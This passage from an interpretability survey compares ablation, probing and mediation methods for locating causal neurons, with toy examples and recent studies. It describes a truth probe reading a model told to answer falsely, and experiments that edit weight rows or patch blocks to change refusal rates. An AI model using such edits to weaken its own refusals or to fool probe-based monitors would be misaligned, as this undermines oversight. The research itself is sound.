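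Ablation would have given very different results. For gender in Spanish, zeroing the top 50 neurons of the difference-of-means ranking changed 1 per cent of the words, and none in the intended way. Shifting the same 50 changed 49 per cent, 37 per cent as intended. Across most languages and properties, Antverg and Belinkov could zero between 200 and 400 of the 768 neurons without affecting the output. One likely reason is that they left the words in the input, so the model only had to reproduce them.

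The SAE experiment by Tiwari and colleagues compares the two kinds of ranking more directly. Its truth probe, on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, even though the model had instructions to answer falsely. If w is the probe's direction, h the stream vector, and feature i has activation f_i and direction d_i, then the probe's score is approximately

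w · h ≈ Σ_i f_i × (w · d_i)

They ranked the 16,384 features by alignment, which is the size of w · d_i, and separately by the average size of the gradient of the "True" minus "False" margin. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, and the overlap stayed between 11 and 14 per cent for lists of 16 to 200 features. Two random lists of 100 would share less than one feature on average, so the rankings are related, but most of the top features in each are not among the top features in the other.

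Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 per cent of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27 per cent. Ablating the probe-only features flipped 6 per cent of answers and mainly affected the probe itself, changing its score by 24 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the shared features. A further comparison used 16 features of each kind and averaged the results over five samples of statements.

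| How the features were chosen | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and activation | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Alignment only | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Gradient only | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Tiwari and colleagues chose the features in the top row by looking for a small set that could reproduce the probe's score on the actual prompts. They used no information about the model's answers, yet ablating these features flipped almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1 per cent. Only 3 of these 16 features were also among the top 16 by alignment.

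A feature can be closely aligned with the probe but never activate on any prompt, in which case it predicts nothing. A feature's contribution to the probe's score is its activation times its alignment, and features chosen using both had the largest effect on the answers. The experiment is strong evidence against judging a feature's importance from the probe's weights alone, but it doesn't show that the features a probe relies on are unimportant. The gradient ranking has a weakness too, since it can favour features that are rarely active. The probe's score may also include a part that is the same for true and false statements, so even the features in the top row may not be the ones that distinguish the two.

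The 16 shared features also seem to support answering "True" whatever the facts are. Ablating them changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 per cent. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2 per cent for shared features against 8.5 per cent for probe-only ones. This evidence comes from a single layer of one model. They also tried the method on a different probe in Qwen3-8B, but the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26 per cent of that probe's score, so the SAE's features could not explain what the probe had detected.

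Kadir and colleagues compared information gain with ablation in five models that had to copy a domain name or an IP address from a record in the prompt. They found between one and nine attention heads per model whose removal specifically impaired the copying. They then ranked the individual entries of those heads' outputs by information gain, which measured how well an entry distinguished prompts with a network record from ordinary questions, and by ablation, which measured how much zeroing the entry lowered the log-probability of the correct answer. The table shows whether the rankings put the same entry first, and how well the top entry by ablation detected network records on the original kind of data and on records from another source.

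| Model | Same top entry? | AUROC, original data | AUROC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Yes | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | No | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | No | 0.969 | 0.463 |

Ablation and information gain ranked the same entry first in only one of the five models, but this is limited evidence that the rankings disagree. In three of the other four, the top entry by ablation was also an excellent predictor. If several entries predict the label almost perfectly, which one ranks first by information gain is close to arbitrary, so comparing the whole rankings would be more informative. The two scores also measure different things, since an entry that responds to the presence of an IP address could have a high information gain without helping the model copy it. Each model also had only one run.

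The clearest mismatch is in Qwen3-8B, where the entry with the largest effect predicted the label no better than a random entry, which had an average AUROC of 0.728. This is less familiar than the opposite case, in which a unit predicts behaviour without causing it. On new data the top entries of all five models became worse detectors, and in Qwen3.5-9B the relation reversed. A unit with a causal role can therefore be a poor basis for a monitor. Detectors that used the whole output of the selected heads kept an AUROC of at least 0.971.

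### Strong statistics and weak effects

Statistical significance, a ranking that comes out the same every time, and a very accurate probe can each make the link between a neuron and a behaviour look strong. Experiments have found cases of each in which the expected effect was missing.

In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for neurons tied to literary style by comparing GPT-2 Medium's activations on passages from Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and on imitations written by GPT-4. Of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 (83 per cent) had significantly different activations on the two sets. Because so many neurons passed, the test does little to distinguish one from another. With about 300 passages, a difference of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to pass.

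Enkhbayar then zeroed the most discriminating neurons in one layer while the model continued sentences from the story. With 50 neurons zeroed, the score for literary style improved by 25.7 per cent, from 0.793 to 0.997. But the effect was inconsistent. Zeroing one neuron lowered the score by 13.4 per cent, zeroing ten raised it by 10.8 per cent, and zeroing neurons in four layers at once lowered it by 20.7 per cent.

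Enkhbayar suggests that these neurons may interfere with literary writing, but the experiment is too weak to establish that. The style score combines only short words, sentence length and commas, so it could rise when a damaged model starts to ramble. The experiment used three prompts and made no comparison with random neurons. The paper also reports the largest difference between the two kinds of text as 1.4 standard deviations in one place and 3.12 in another. The study does illustrate that a neuron's response to text the model reads is a poor predictor of its effect on text the model writes.

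Reproducibility is a better sign than significance, but it can also mislead. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of choosing which parts of a model to remove. The parts are rows of weight matrices, and each row computes one number inside an attention or MLP block. In a gated MLP, zeroing either a neuron's gate row or its up row silences the neuron, because it makes one of the two factors in the neuron's activation zero.

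They ranked all rows of Llama 3.1 8B with 8 texts and again with 128, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Then they zeroed the 30 per cent of rows that each method ranked least important. If a method's ranking is right, the model should still predict text reasonably well. They measured this by perplexity, which equals N for a model that guesses evenly among N tokens.

| Method | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity without the "least important" rows |
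|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most stable methods left Llama 3.1 worse than a model that guesses at random from its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Ranking rows by average activity is stable because a few texts are enough to estimate the average, but that average does not depend on what later layers do with a row's output. The two more successful methods trace the model's output back to its components, as attribution patching does, and their scores vary more from text to text.

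The same methods gave similar results on refusal. Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that favoured compliant openings such as "Sure" over ones such as "Unfortunately", and that did so more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Zeroing the rows chosen by relevance propagation raised the refusal rate for hateful requests from about 49 to 81 per cent. Zeroing random rows from the same layers lowered it to 27 per cent, and zeroing the rows with the highest mean activation lowered it to 12 per cent. The edit had side effects, including a drop of 22 to 34 points on school maths problems in the two categories where it worked best.

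Mean activation is easy to beat on this task because it ignores the difference between harmful and harmless requests. A difference of means or a probe might have done much better, but the comparison includes neither. It does show that methods can succeed with different rows. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation both produced refusals, but their top 1 per cent of rows had a Jaccard index of only 3 to 6 per cent, so each list shared roughly 6 to 11 per cent of its rows with the other.

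Xun also found high probe accuracy without an effect in the Pythia models. The probes were already almost perfect after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, when the models' own answers were still much worse. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the AUROC of the answer margin started at about 0.52, close to guessing, and reached 0.91 only at the end of training. The early probes were therefore probably detecting something in the prompt that the models had not yet learned to use.

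During training, the variation in the largest model's activations along the probe's direction grew 57-fold. Yet steering along that direction by one unit never changed the margin by more than 0.016 logits in any model at any stage. Five cases stood out from random directions. Four of them occurred within the first 2,000 steps and moved the margin the wrong way. The fifth was a helpful effect in the largest model at step 8,000, which had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of the 48 comparisons would be expected to stand out by chance.

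Xun's measurements never show a lasting causal stage, although the title says representations become readable "before they become causal". The measurements also cover only one direction at one layer. A probe can find a direction that separates the labels well even if later layers depend on a different one, so the model may still use the information through that other direction. In the three largest models, the measurement was too noisy to detect effects of the size seen elsewhere. A repetition on two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

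### Neurons that commit a Sudoku model to a move

The closest match between prediction and effect comes from a much smaller model. Kniazev and Fijalkow (*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, 2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions of Sudoku puzzles, in which each token places one digit in one cell. The model filled in 97.5 per cent of new grids correctly.

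They searched the last MLP layer for neurons that respond when only one digit can still go in a particular cell. For each pair of neuron and cell, they computed an activation gap:

gap = mean activation with one possible digit − highest mean activation with any other number of possible digits

This is a predictive score, much like the difference of means, but it uses a stricter comparison. A neuron that responds to nearly finished cells in general would also be active when two digits remain, so its gap would be small. Of about 280,000 pairs, nearly all had gaps close to zero. A small, clearly separate group, containing 91 neurons, had gaps above 3. Of the 81 cells, 71 had one of these neurons each and the other ten had two each.

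To test the neurons' effect, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 1,000 boards on which two cells each had a single possible digit. They set the neuron or neurons for one of the cells to their average activation and measured both moves in the same run. The logit of the correct digit in that cell fell by 11.4, and its probability fell by 0.59. The logit of the correct digit in the other cell rose by 0.66. The other cell is a good control because the board, the prompt and the kind of move are the same.

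The neurons have this effect through their output weights. Multiplying such a neuron's output vector by the vocabulary matrix gives an average boost of 3.00 to digits in the neuron's own cell and −0.02 to digits in other empty cells. Since this calculation uses only the weights, 3.00 should be the boost per unit of activation, and an activation of about 3.8 would account for the drop of 11.4. In the last layer, only the final rescaling comes between the neuron and the logits, so prediction, mechanism and effect can be checked against each other.

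However, the neuron determines whether the model fills the cell now, not which digit it writes there. It raises the scores of all nine digits for that cell almost equally, and the correct digit already ranked first among the nine in 98.8 per cent of cases before the last MLP. If the researchers had measured the margin between the correct digit and another digit in the same cell, ablating the neuron would have shown almost no effect, and they might have mistaken the neuron for a read-out.

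Directions found by probes had large effects in this model too. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained probes to detect whether a digit was present in a row, column or box. They changed the stream along three of these directions to indicate that the digit the model was about to place was already in the cell's row, column and box. At the layer where this worked best, the logit of that move fell by about 25, and the model chose a different move in over 99 per cent of cases. Most of the new moves were valid on the original board, so the model had not simply broken down.

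### What separates the cases

One difference is whether the score reflects how active a unit is on the prompts in question. In the image networks, selectivity predicted damage much better when combined with high activity, and in Gemma, alignment with the probe worked much better when combined with activation. High activity also makes an ablation a larger disturbance, but this can't explain all of the differences in Gemma. Ablating the 16 shared features removed only 5.7 per cent of the stream's length, against 13.9 per cent for the 16 features with the highest alignment, yet it flipped twice as many answers.

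It also matters whether the label corresponds to something the model has to compute. The program that wrote the Sudoku solutions always filled cells that had only one possible digit before trying anything else. A model trained to predict its moves therefore needs to recognise such cells, and a neuron that does so is likely to be useful. In the Pythia experiments, by contrast, probes could predict the label long before the models could use it to answer, so a label found in the activations may describe only the prompt.

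A predictive neuron may also seem to have no effect because the behaviour metric measures the wrong consequence. Overall accuracy hid the effect of the bed unit, and comparing digits in one cell would have hidden the effect of a Sudoku neuron.

The Sudoku neurons also had few duplicates and no later layers that could respond to their removal. In larger models, many units can carry the same information, as the nearly separate sets of refusal rows suggest, and an early neuron's signal passes through dozens of layers before it reaches the output. The experiments differ in all these respects, so they can't show which matters most. Repeating the Sudoku search in each earlier layer would help, because it would change the number of layers after the neuron while keeping the model, label and metric the same.

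## Layer-by-layer ablation designs that separate drivers from mediators

In the example with D, M and R, ablating the neurons one at a time could not show whether M passes on D's signal or is a second driver. To find out, researchers have to intervene in one layer and measure the effects in later ones. There are five main designs for this, and the more informative ones need more runs of the model.

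### Why neurons in one layer do not affect each other

Two neurons, i and j, in the same layer and at the same token compute their activations from the same vector x. Zeroing neuron i removes a_i × w_i from what the layer adds to the residual stream. The layer adds its output only after computing all its activations, so the ablation changes neither x nor a_j. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) presents this argument and its counterpart for neurons in different layers.

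Let neuron k be in a later layer, with input x_k. The term a_i × w_i is part of that input, so zeroing neuron i changes the two dot products that determine k's activation. Leaving aside the rescaling step and any reaction from components in between,

change in gate_k · x_k = −a_i × (gate_k · w_i)

change in up_k · x_k = −a_i × (up_k · w_i)

Suppose a_i is 3, gate_k · w_i is 0.5 and up_k · w_i is 0. Suppose also that gate_k · x_k and up_k · x_k are both 2 in the normal run. Zeroing neuron i lowers gate_k · x_k from 2 to 0.5. With SiLU, the activation of neuron k then falls from about 3.5 to about 0.6. If both dot products with w_i were zero, neuron i could affect neuron k only through components between them.

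Researchers can therefore ablate all the selected neurons in one layer together, knowing that none of them passes on another's signal. The neurons' contributions to the residual stream add exactly, but their effects on the behaviour may not, because later layers and the final rescaling step respond non-linearly to the sum. Liu, Li and Wu's statement that the effects of two neurons in the same layer add exactly is therefore true only of the contributions to the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and colleagues compared the effect of ablating two neurons together with the sum of their separate effects. The average discrepancy was 6.4 per cent of the joint effect for pairs in the same layer and 25.9 per cent for pairs in different layers. Many of the same-layer pairs were in the last layer, where only the final rescaling can cause a discrepancy, so the discrepancy may be larger for same-layer pairs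 in earlier layers.

### Ablating one layer at a time

In the simplest design, the experimenter sets the selected neurons in one layer to their average activations, without intervening on any other layer, and measures the drop in Y. The experimenter then repeats the measurement with many random sets of the same number of neurons from that layer before moving on to the next layer.

The random sets have to come from the same layer because ablations in early layers tend to do more damage whatever they remove. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, left the first MLP of Pythia-1B out of their analysis because ablating it was "globally destructive". Suppose that ablating 20 selected neurons lowers Y by 1.0 in layer 2 and by 0.6 in layer 20, while ablating 20 random neurons lowers Y by 0.9 in layer 2 and by 0.1 in layer 20. The selected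 neurons then have a larger effect relative to random ones in layer 20 (0.5) than in layer 2 (0.1), even though the raw drop is larger in layer 2.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) shows why a comparison within one layer is useful. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues studied AION-1, a transformer from the research group Polymathic AI with about 300 million parameters, trained on astronomical observations. With a small network on top, it estimates a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates how far away it is. Giving it images as well as brightness measurements raises R², the share of the variation in redshift that the predictions account for, from 0.869 to 0.931. When they replaced the first layer's contribution with the one it makes for another galaxy's image, R² fell to −0.11, worse than always guessing the average. No other layer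 had such an effect by itself. The first layer's position alone could explain part of this effect, since all eleven later layers depend on it.

They then zeroed the twelve attention heads of the first layer one at a time. These heads are all in the same layer, so position can't explain differences between them. Zeroing head 3 lowered R² by 0.052, while zeroing any other head lowered it by at most 0.003. Zeroing head 1, whose output best predicted redshift and a galaxy's apparent size, had almost no effect.

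Ablating single layers doesn't separate drivers from mediators, but adding one joint ablation gives a first hint. In the original D–M–R network, ablating layer 5 lowers Y by 3, and ablating M and R in layer 10 lowers it by 2. Ablating both layers lowers Y by only 3, because ablating D already removes M's signal. In the version where M works independently of D, ablating both layers lowers Y by 5, the sum of the separate effects. A joint effect smaller than that sum therefore suggests mediation but doesn't prove it, since two independent drivers produce the same pattern if losing either one is enough to abolish the behaviour.

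### Recording which later neurons change

The next design is to ablate the upstream neuron and record the activations of the later candidates. Neurons differ in scale, so the usual measure is the change relative to the neuron's normal spread:

shift of k = (a_k with i ablated − a_k normally) / standard deviation of a_k

When D is set to zero, M and R both fall from 1 to 0 in the original network, but M stays at 1 in the version with two drivers. The three separate ablations could not show this difference. In the original network, however, the recording alone doesn't distinguish M from R, because both respond to D.

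If D affects M and M affects Y, M does not necessarily carry any of D's effect on Y. Suppose M is normally 3 and Y depends on M only when M is below 1. Zeroing M lowers Y. Zeroing D lowers M only from 3 to 2, which does not change Y, so M carries none of D's effect.

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad et al., 2026) applied this design to single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model completes prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". An attention head in layer 14 copies information about the first number to the last token of the second number, and MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 then compare the two. Attribution patching pointed to six neurons in each layer. Most of the layer-14 neurons respond only when the numbers fall in certain ranges, while neurons in layer 15 indicate which number is larger over the whole range.

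Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues set one layer-14 neuron at a time to its value from a prompt with a different larger number, then measured the shift in each of the six layer-15 neurons, giving a table of 36 possible connections. They also calculated the cosine between each layer-14 neuron's output vector and each layer-15 neuron's gate vector, which is the term gate_k · w_i in the derivation above divided by the vectors' lengths. Comparing the two tables shows whether a measured shift could come from a direct connection in the weights or must have come another way, for instance through the up vector.

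### Holding later candidates at their normal values

To find out how much of an upstream neuron's effect passes through the later candidates, researchers can ablate it while preventing the candidates from responding. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the prompt normally and store the candidates' activations.
2. Run it again with the upstream neuron ablated, and measure the drop in Y.
3. Repeat the ablation while overwriting the candidates with their stored activations, and measure the drop again.
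4. Repeat step 3 with equally many random neurons from the candidates' layers.

The mediated fraction is the share of the effect that disappears when the candidates can't respond:

mediated fraction = 1 − (drop with candidates held) / (drop with candidates free)

In the D–M–R network, Y is 2M + D − 1.5, and all three neurons equal 1 when a request mentions a weapon. The table shows what happens when D is zero.

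| Held at its normal value | D | M | R | Y | Drop in Y | Mediated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 3 | – |
| M | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| M and R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |

M carries two thirds of D's effect, and the remaining third goes directly from D to Y. Holding R changes nothing, although R responds to D just as strongly as M does. In the network with two drivers, holding M would also change nothing, because M stays at 1. This design therefore separates mediators from both read-outs and other drivers.

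Researchers need to hold the candidates at every token from the ablated one onwards, or part of the signal may pass through a token they left free. Holding the candidates without any ablation should reproduce the normal run exactly, which makes it a good test of the code. The fraction is unreliable when the upstream effect is close to zero, because it divides by that effect. A negative fraction means that the ablation did more damage with the candidates held. This happens if a candidate normally compensates for the loss of the upstream neuron, which is called self-repair.

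The astronomy study illustrates why step 4 is necessary. Zhang and colleagues tested whether later heads pass on the effect of head 3. They used gradients to screen all 144 heads and kept four later ones that also had an effect when ablated. On the 20 per cent of galaxies most obscured by dust, holding these four at their normal values gave a mediated fraction of 0.030, while holding four control heads from the same layers gave −0.041. Fixing control heads can thus move the result by about as much as fixing the candidates did. Even measured against the control value, the four candidates account for only about 7 per cent of head 3's effect. The search did not include MLPs, so the effect may pass through those, through many heads with small contributions, or directly to the output.

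Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues used the same design with their twelve comparator neurons, six in layer 14 and six in layer 15. As the upstream intervention, they patched the part of the layer-14 stream that holds the two numbers, so that the model treated the other number as the larger. When they held the twelve neurons at their unpatched values, the patch changed the model's answer much less often. Twelve random neurons served as the control. This is good evidence that the comparison passes through the selected neurons. But because the researchers held both layers' neurons at once, the result doesn't show how much of the layer-14 neurons' effect passes through those in layer 15. Patching only the layer-14 neurons while holding those in layer 15 would measure that.

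The candidates can also be whole blocks. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), Weng, He and colleagues copied the outputs of some attention blocks from a run on a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one, and vice versa, and measured the change in a refusal score. They then repeated this while restoring selected later MLP outputs to their normal values, which removed 26.5 to 82.8 per cent of the change, depending on the model. As a control, they instead restored the attention outputs in the same later layers, so that the number and depth of the restored blocks stayed the same and only their type differed. This removed at most 19.2 per cent of the change, and in two of the three models it made the change larger.

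The component that mediates a neuron's effect can change during training. Yao and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement throughout Pythia-1B's training, using phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". They replaced a neuron's activation with its value for the opposite grammatical number and measured how much the model's choice of verb changed. They then repeated the test while blocking what one attention head carries from that neuron's token to the token where the model predicts the verb. The difference between the two results is the part of the neuron's effect that goes through that head.

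The model had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when its accuracy was 99.0 per cent, and it finished training at 94.8 per cent. Early on, most of the signal went through a head in layer 15. By the end it went mainly through a head in layer 13, and most of the important neurons were different too. Tracking only the model's answers would have revealed little change. A mediator found in one version of a model may therefore not be the mediator after further training.

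Yao and colleagues used the final version to build a circuit of ten neurons at the subject, the layer-13 head, and eight neurons at the token where the model predicts the verb. Ablating this circuit removed 78 per cent of the model's preference for the correct verb, compared with 83 per cent when they ablated the head and every MLP neuron in the layers and positions they considered. They call the eight neurons at the verb-predicting token "readout neurons", but these are mediators in the causal sense, because they depend on the head's signal and affect which verb the model predicts.

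### Restoring one candidate

Holding a group of candidates shows what the group carries, but not which member carries it. To find out, researchers ablate the upstream neurons and restore one candidate at a time. The result is usually the share of Y that comes back:

recovery = (Y with candidate restored − Y ablated) / (Y normal − Y ablated)

In the D–M–R network, zeroing D lowers Y from 1.5 to −1.5. Restoring M then raises Y to 0.5, a recovery of 2/3, while restoring R leaves Y at −1.5. Restoring a single candidate is the same intervention as holding it fixed in the previous design, so the recovery equals the candidate's mediated fraction. The new information comes from comparing the recovery for each candidate with the recovery for the group.

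Individual recoveries need not add up to the group's recovery. Suppose D activates M1, M1 activates M2, and only M2 affects Y. Restoring either M1 or M2 brings back the full effect, so their individual recoveries add up to twice that effect. If D activates M1 and M2 separately and the behaviour needs both, restoring either one alone brings back nothing, but restoring both brings back the full effect. A recovery of zero is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a read-out, unless restoring the neuron along with others also adds nothing.

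Comparing numbers is a natural example of a task that needs two signals. Hindupur and colleagues found that restoring a single attention head had almost no effect when the rest of the residual stream still came from the altered prompt. They therefore restored the head together with the residual stream from the previous layer, and compared the result with restoring that stream alone. This comparison showed a gain from adding the head.

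### Changing a single connection

Path patching changes what one component receives from another and leaves all other connections as they were. To cut the connection from neuron i to neuron k, one removes i's contribution from k's input only, recomputes k's activation, and lets the new activation affect the rest of the network.

In the example, D has three outgoing connections, to M, R and Y. Cutting the connection to M sets M to zero but leaves D at 1, so Y falls by 2. Cutting the connection to R changes R but not Y. Cutting the direct connection to Y lowers Y by 1. These drops of 2, 0 and 1 add up to D's total effect of 3 because the network has no non-linear steps. In a real model, the drops may not add up to the total effect, for the same reasons that individual recoveries may not.

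Zhang and colleagues cut the connections from head 3 to six later heads. Cutting the connection to a head in layer 5 lowered R² the most, by 7.1 per cent of the drop from zeroing head 3 completely. The next two largest drops were 4.7 and 4.0 per cent, and cutting any of eight control connections produced a drop of less than 0.2 per cent. Three of the six heads therefore seem to carry a little of head 3's effect, which the test with the heads held fixed could not establish.

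Cutting the connection still changed the receiving heads' outputs, by 79 to 105 per cent of their normal size in the four main candidates and by 49 to 79 per cent in the control heads. The control heads therefore respond strongly to head 3 but pass on almost none of its effect on the prediction, much as R responds to D. A researcher who recorded only which later heads changed could easily have mistaken the control heads for mediators.

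The main drawback of path patching is the number of connections to test. Six neurons in one layer and six in another have 36 between them, but two full layers of Pythia-6.9B have about 268 million. Researchers therefore use it only after other methods have produced a short list of neurons. They also have to state whether components between the two neurons may respond to the ablation, since this determines whether the result concerns one direct connection or several routes to the same neuron.

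The next table gives the typical pattern for each role. Every row except the first shows what happens to the neuron in question when researchers ablate an earlier neuron from the set under study.

| Intervention | Driver | Mediator | Read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the neuron itself | Y changes more than for random neurons in its layer | Y changes more than for random neurons in its layer | No more change than for random neurons |
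| Ablate an earlier neuron and record this one | No change | Changes | May change |
| Ablate an earlier neuron and hold this one | Earlier neuron's effect stays the same | Earlier neuron's effect shrinks | Earlier neuron's effect stays the same |
| Ablate an earlier neuron and restore only this one | Nothing returns | Part or all of Y returns | Nothing returns |
| Cut the connection from an earlier neuron | Y stays the same | Y changes | Y stays the same |

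A neuron that gets only part of its signal from the set will show a mixture of the driver and mediator patterns. The driver column applies only if the researcher has ablated every earlier neuron in the set, because a neuron that does not depend on one of them may depend on another.

### Comparing direct and total scores

Researchers can use gradients to compare direct and total effects quickly before running any of these experiments. Yao and colleagues gave each neuron a total score, which lets the gradient flow through everything after the neuron, and a direct score, which blocks the gradient at all later MLPs. The direct score therefore counts only effects that reach the output through the residual stream and attention. The two scores shared 42 of their 50 highest-ranked neurons, but only 356 of their top 1,024.

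The direct score undervalues neurons that act through later MLPs, and these neurons are the most likely to drive a chain of neurons. The total score can count the same effect in full for both a driver and its mediator, just as separate ablations count the two units that M passes on once for D and again for M. A large gap between a neuron's two scores is a reason to look for mediators in later MLPs. In this study, the choice of score hardly affected the conclusions, since all 18 neurons in the final circuit ranked in the top 35 on both scores.

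### Where a capability is written in the weights

All of these designs trace a signal through a model whose weights are fixed. A different question is which weights training changed to create a capability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, address it by comparing a base model with a version of the same model that has had further training to follow instructions. For a single neuron, they replace gate_j, up_j and w_j in the base model with the values from the trained version. The prompt stays the same. The effect of component c is

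E(c) = (F of base model with c replaced − F of base model) / (F of trained model − F of base model)

averaged over prompts. F measures how closely the stream vector at a chosen layer points in a direction linked to following the instruction. A value of 1 means that the new weights of this one component close the whole gap between the models.

Weight patching and activation patching give different results in the D–M–R network. Suppose that in the base model D stays at zero even when a request mentions a weapon, and that further training changed only D's weights. On such a request, Y is −1.5 in the base model and 1.5 in the trained model. Copying M's activation from the trained model into the base model raises Y to 0.5, which closes two thirds of the gap. Copying M's weights does nothing, because training didn't change them. Copying D's weights closes the whole gap. Activation patching therefore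 measures a large effect at M even though the signal comes from D, while weight patching measures only the effect of changes in a component's own weights.

Sun and colleagues applied activation patching and weight patching to three pairs of Llama models and six simple instructions, such as answering in capital letters or without commas. They examined the capital-letters instruction most closely. There, activation patching mainly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, and weight patching mainly picked out neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of the behaviour. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. In later layers, too, restoring neurons recovered more of the behaviour than restoring heads.

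They conclude that the capability has three stages. Early neurons are the source, where training stored the capability. Heads in the middle layers then gather the signal and route it to where it is used (aggregation), and later neurons turn it into output (execution). To check the link between the first two stages, they traced backwards from the 20 most important heads to the neurons that supply them. On average, weight patching had also identified about 35 per cent of these neurons. The two methods aren't independent, however, because both multiply each weight's change during training by a gradient, so some overlap would be expected even if the neurons did not supply the heads.

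Exact weight patching is slow for neurons. Testing them all took about 25 hours for the smallest model (3 billion parameters) and 20 days for the largest (13 billion), while a gradient estimate took less than half a minute for either. The two methods shared about 80 per cent of their top 1,000 neurons for the smallest model but 49 per cent for the largest, so the estimate is better suited to choosing candidates than to replacing the exact test.

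"Source" is narrower than "driver" here because, as Sun and colleagues make clear, it refers to a difference between two particular models. A neuron that further training left unchanged from the base model scores zero, however much the behaviour depends on it. F also measures an internal direction instead of the behaviour. The researchers could use only six of the instructions in their test set because the directions for the rest were too weak.

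### Impossible states and missing candidates

Holding a neuron while ablating its source puts the model in a state that no prompt produces. In the D–M–R network, M always equals D, so the combination of D at 0 and M at 1 never occurs in normal use. This can distort the result. Add a neuron N in a later layer that responds only when M exceeds D:

N = max(0, M − D)

Y = 2M + D − N − 1.5

N is zero on every prompt, so the model behaves as before, and zeroing D still lowers Y by 3. But zeroing D while holding M fixed makes N equal 1, and Y falls by 2 instead of 1. The mediated fraction drops from 2/3 to 1/3 because of a neuron that is never active in normal use. Holding random neurons fixed as a control reveals only part of this problem, because it doesn't create the same conflict between D and M. Replacing D's activation with its value from a similar prompt, instead of zero, makes each value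 realistic but leaves the combination unusual.

The answer also depends on which candidate mediators the researcher chooses. If M is not among them, its share of the effect looks like a direct effect of D. If the candidates are very broad, almost any choice may appear to mediate the effect. Weng and colleagues compared their selected MLP layers with the same number of randomly chosen later ones. In Qwen3-8B, intervening on the selected layers removed 65 to 69 per cent of the upstream change, compared with about 30 per cent for the random layers. In Gemma 4 12B, in one of the two directions, the selected layers accounted for 86.6 per cent and the random ones for 84.4 per cent. Most of that change passed through later MLPs, but the small difference gives little reason to single out the selected layers.

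Averaging over prompts can also hide differences between them. If a neuron's signal goes through M1 on half of the prompts and through M2 on the rest, M1 and M2 will each seem to mediate about half of the effect, although only one of them carries all of it on any given prompt. Calculating the fraction separately for different kinds of prompt would reveal this.

In a language model, researchers can check whether their list of candidate mediators is missing important components. A neuron at an earlier token can affect the next-token prediction only through later components. If holding the candidates fixed removes only 40 per cent of the neuron's effect, the other 60 per cent passes through components that the researchers left out, apart from distortions of the kind N causes. A neuron at the final token can also affect the prediction directly. Researchers can calculate this direct effect from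 the weights and compare it with the effect that remains when the candidates are held fixed.

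## Why an ablation can misjudge a neuron

In the D–M–R network, zeroing M lowered Y by exactly the 2 units that M contributes, because no other neuron compensated. In a real network, later neurons may compensate, or the same information may reach the output by another route, so ablating a neuron that causes the behaviour may change little or nothing.

### Backups

Add a neuron B in layer 14 that responds only when D is active and M is not:

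B = 2 × max(0, D − M)

Y = 2M + D + B − 1.5

M equals D on every normal prompt, so B stays at zero and the model behaves as before. The table shows what happens on a request that mentions a weapon.

| Intervention | D | M | B | Y | Drop in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Zero M | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Zero B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Zero M and hold B at its normal value | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 2 |

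Ablating M alone now makes it look like a read-out, although the model uses it on every such request. Ablating M while holding B at its normal value reveals the missing 2 units. Restoring M after zeroing D also reveals them, because B stays inactive when D is zero.

This is self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct contribution

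With Y in place of the logit, zeroing M changes M's direct contribution by −2 and Y by 0, so the self-repair is 2. McGrath and colleagues earlier found that knocking out one attention layer made another increase its effect. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. It surprised them because layers aren't knocked out in normal use, so it isn't obvious why training would produce this compensation.

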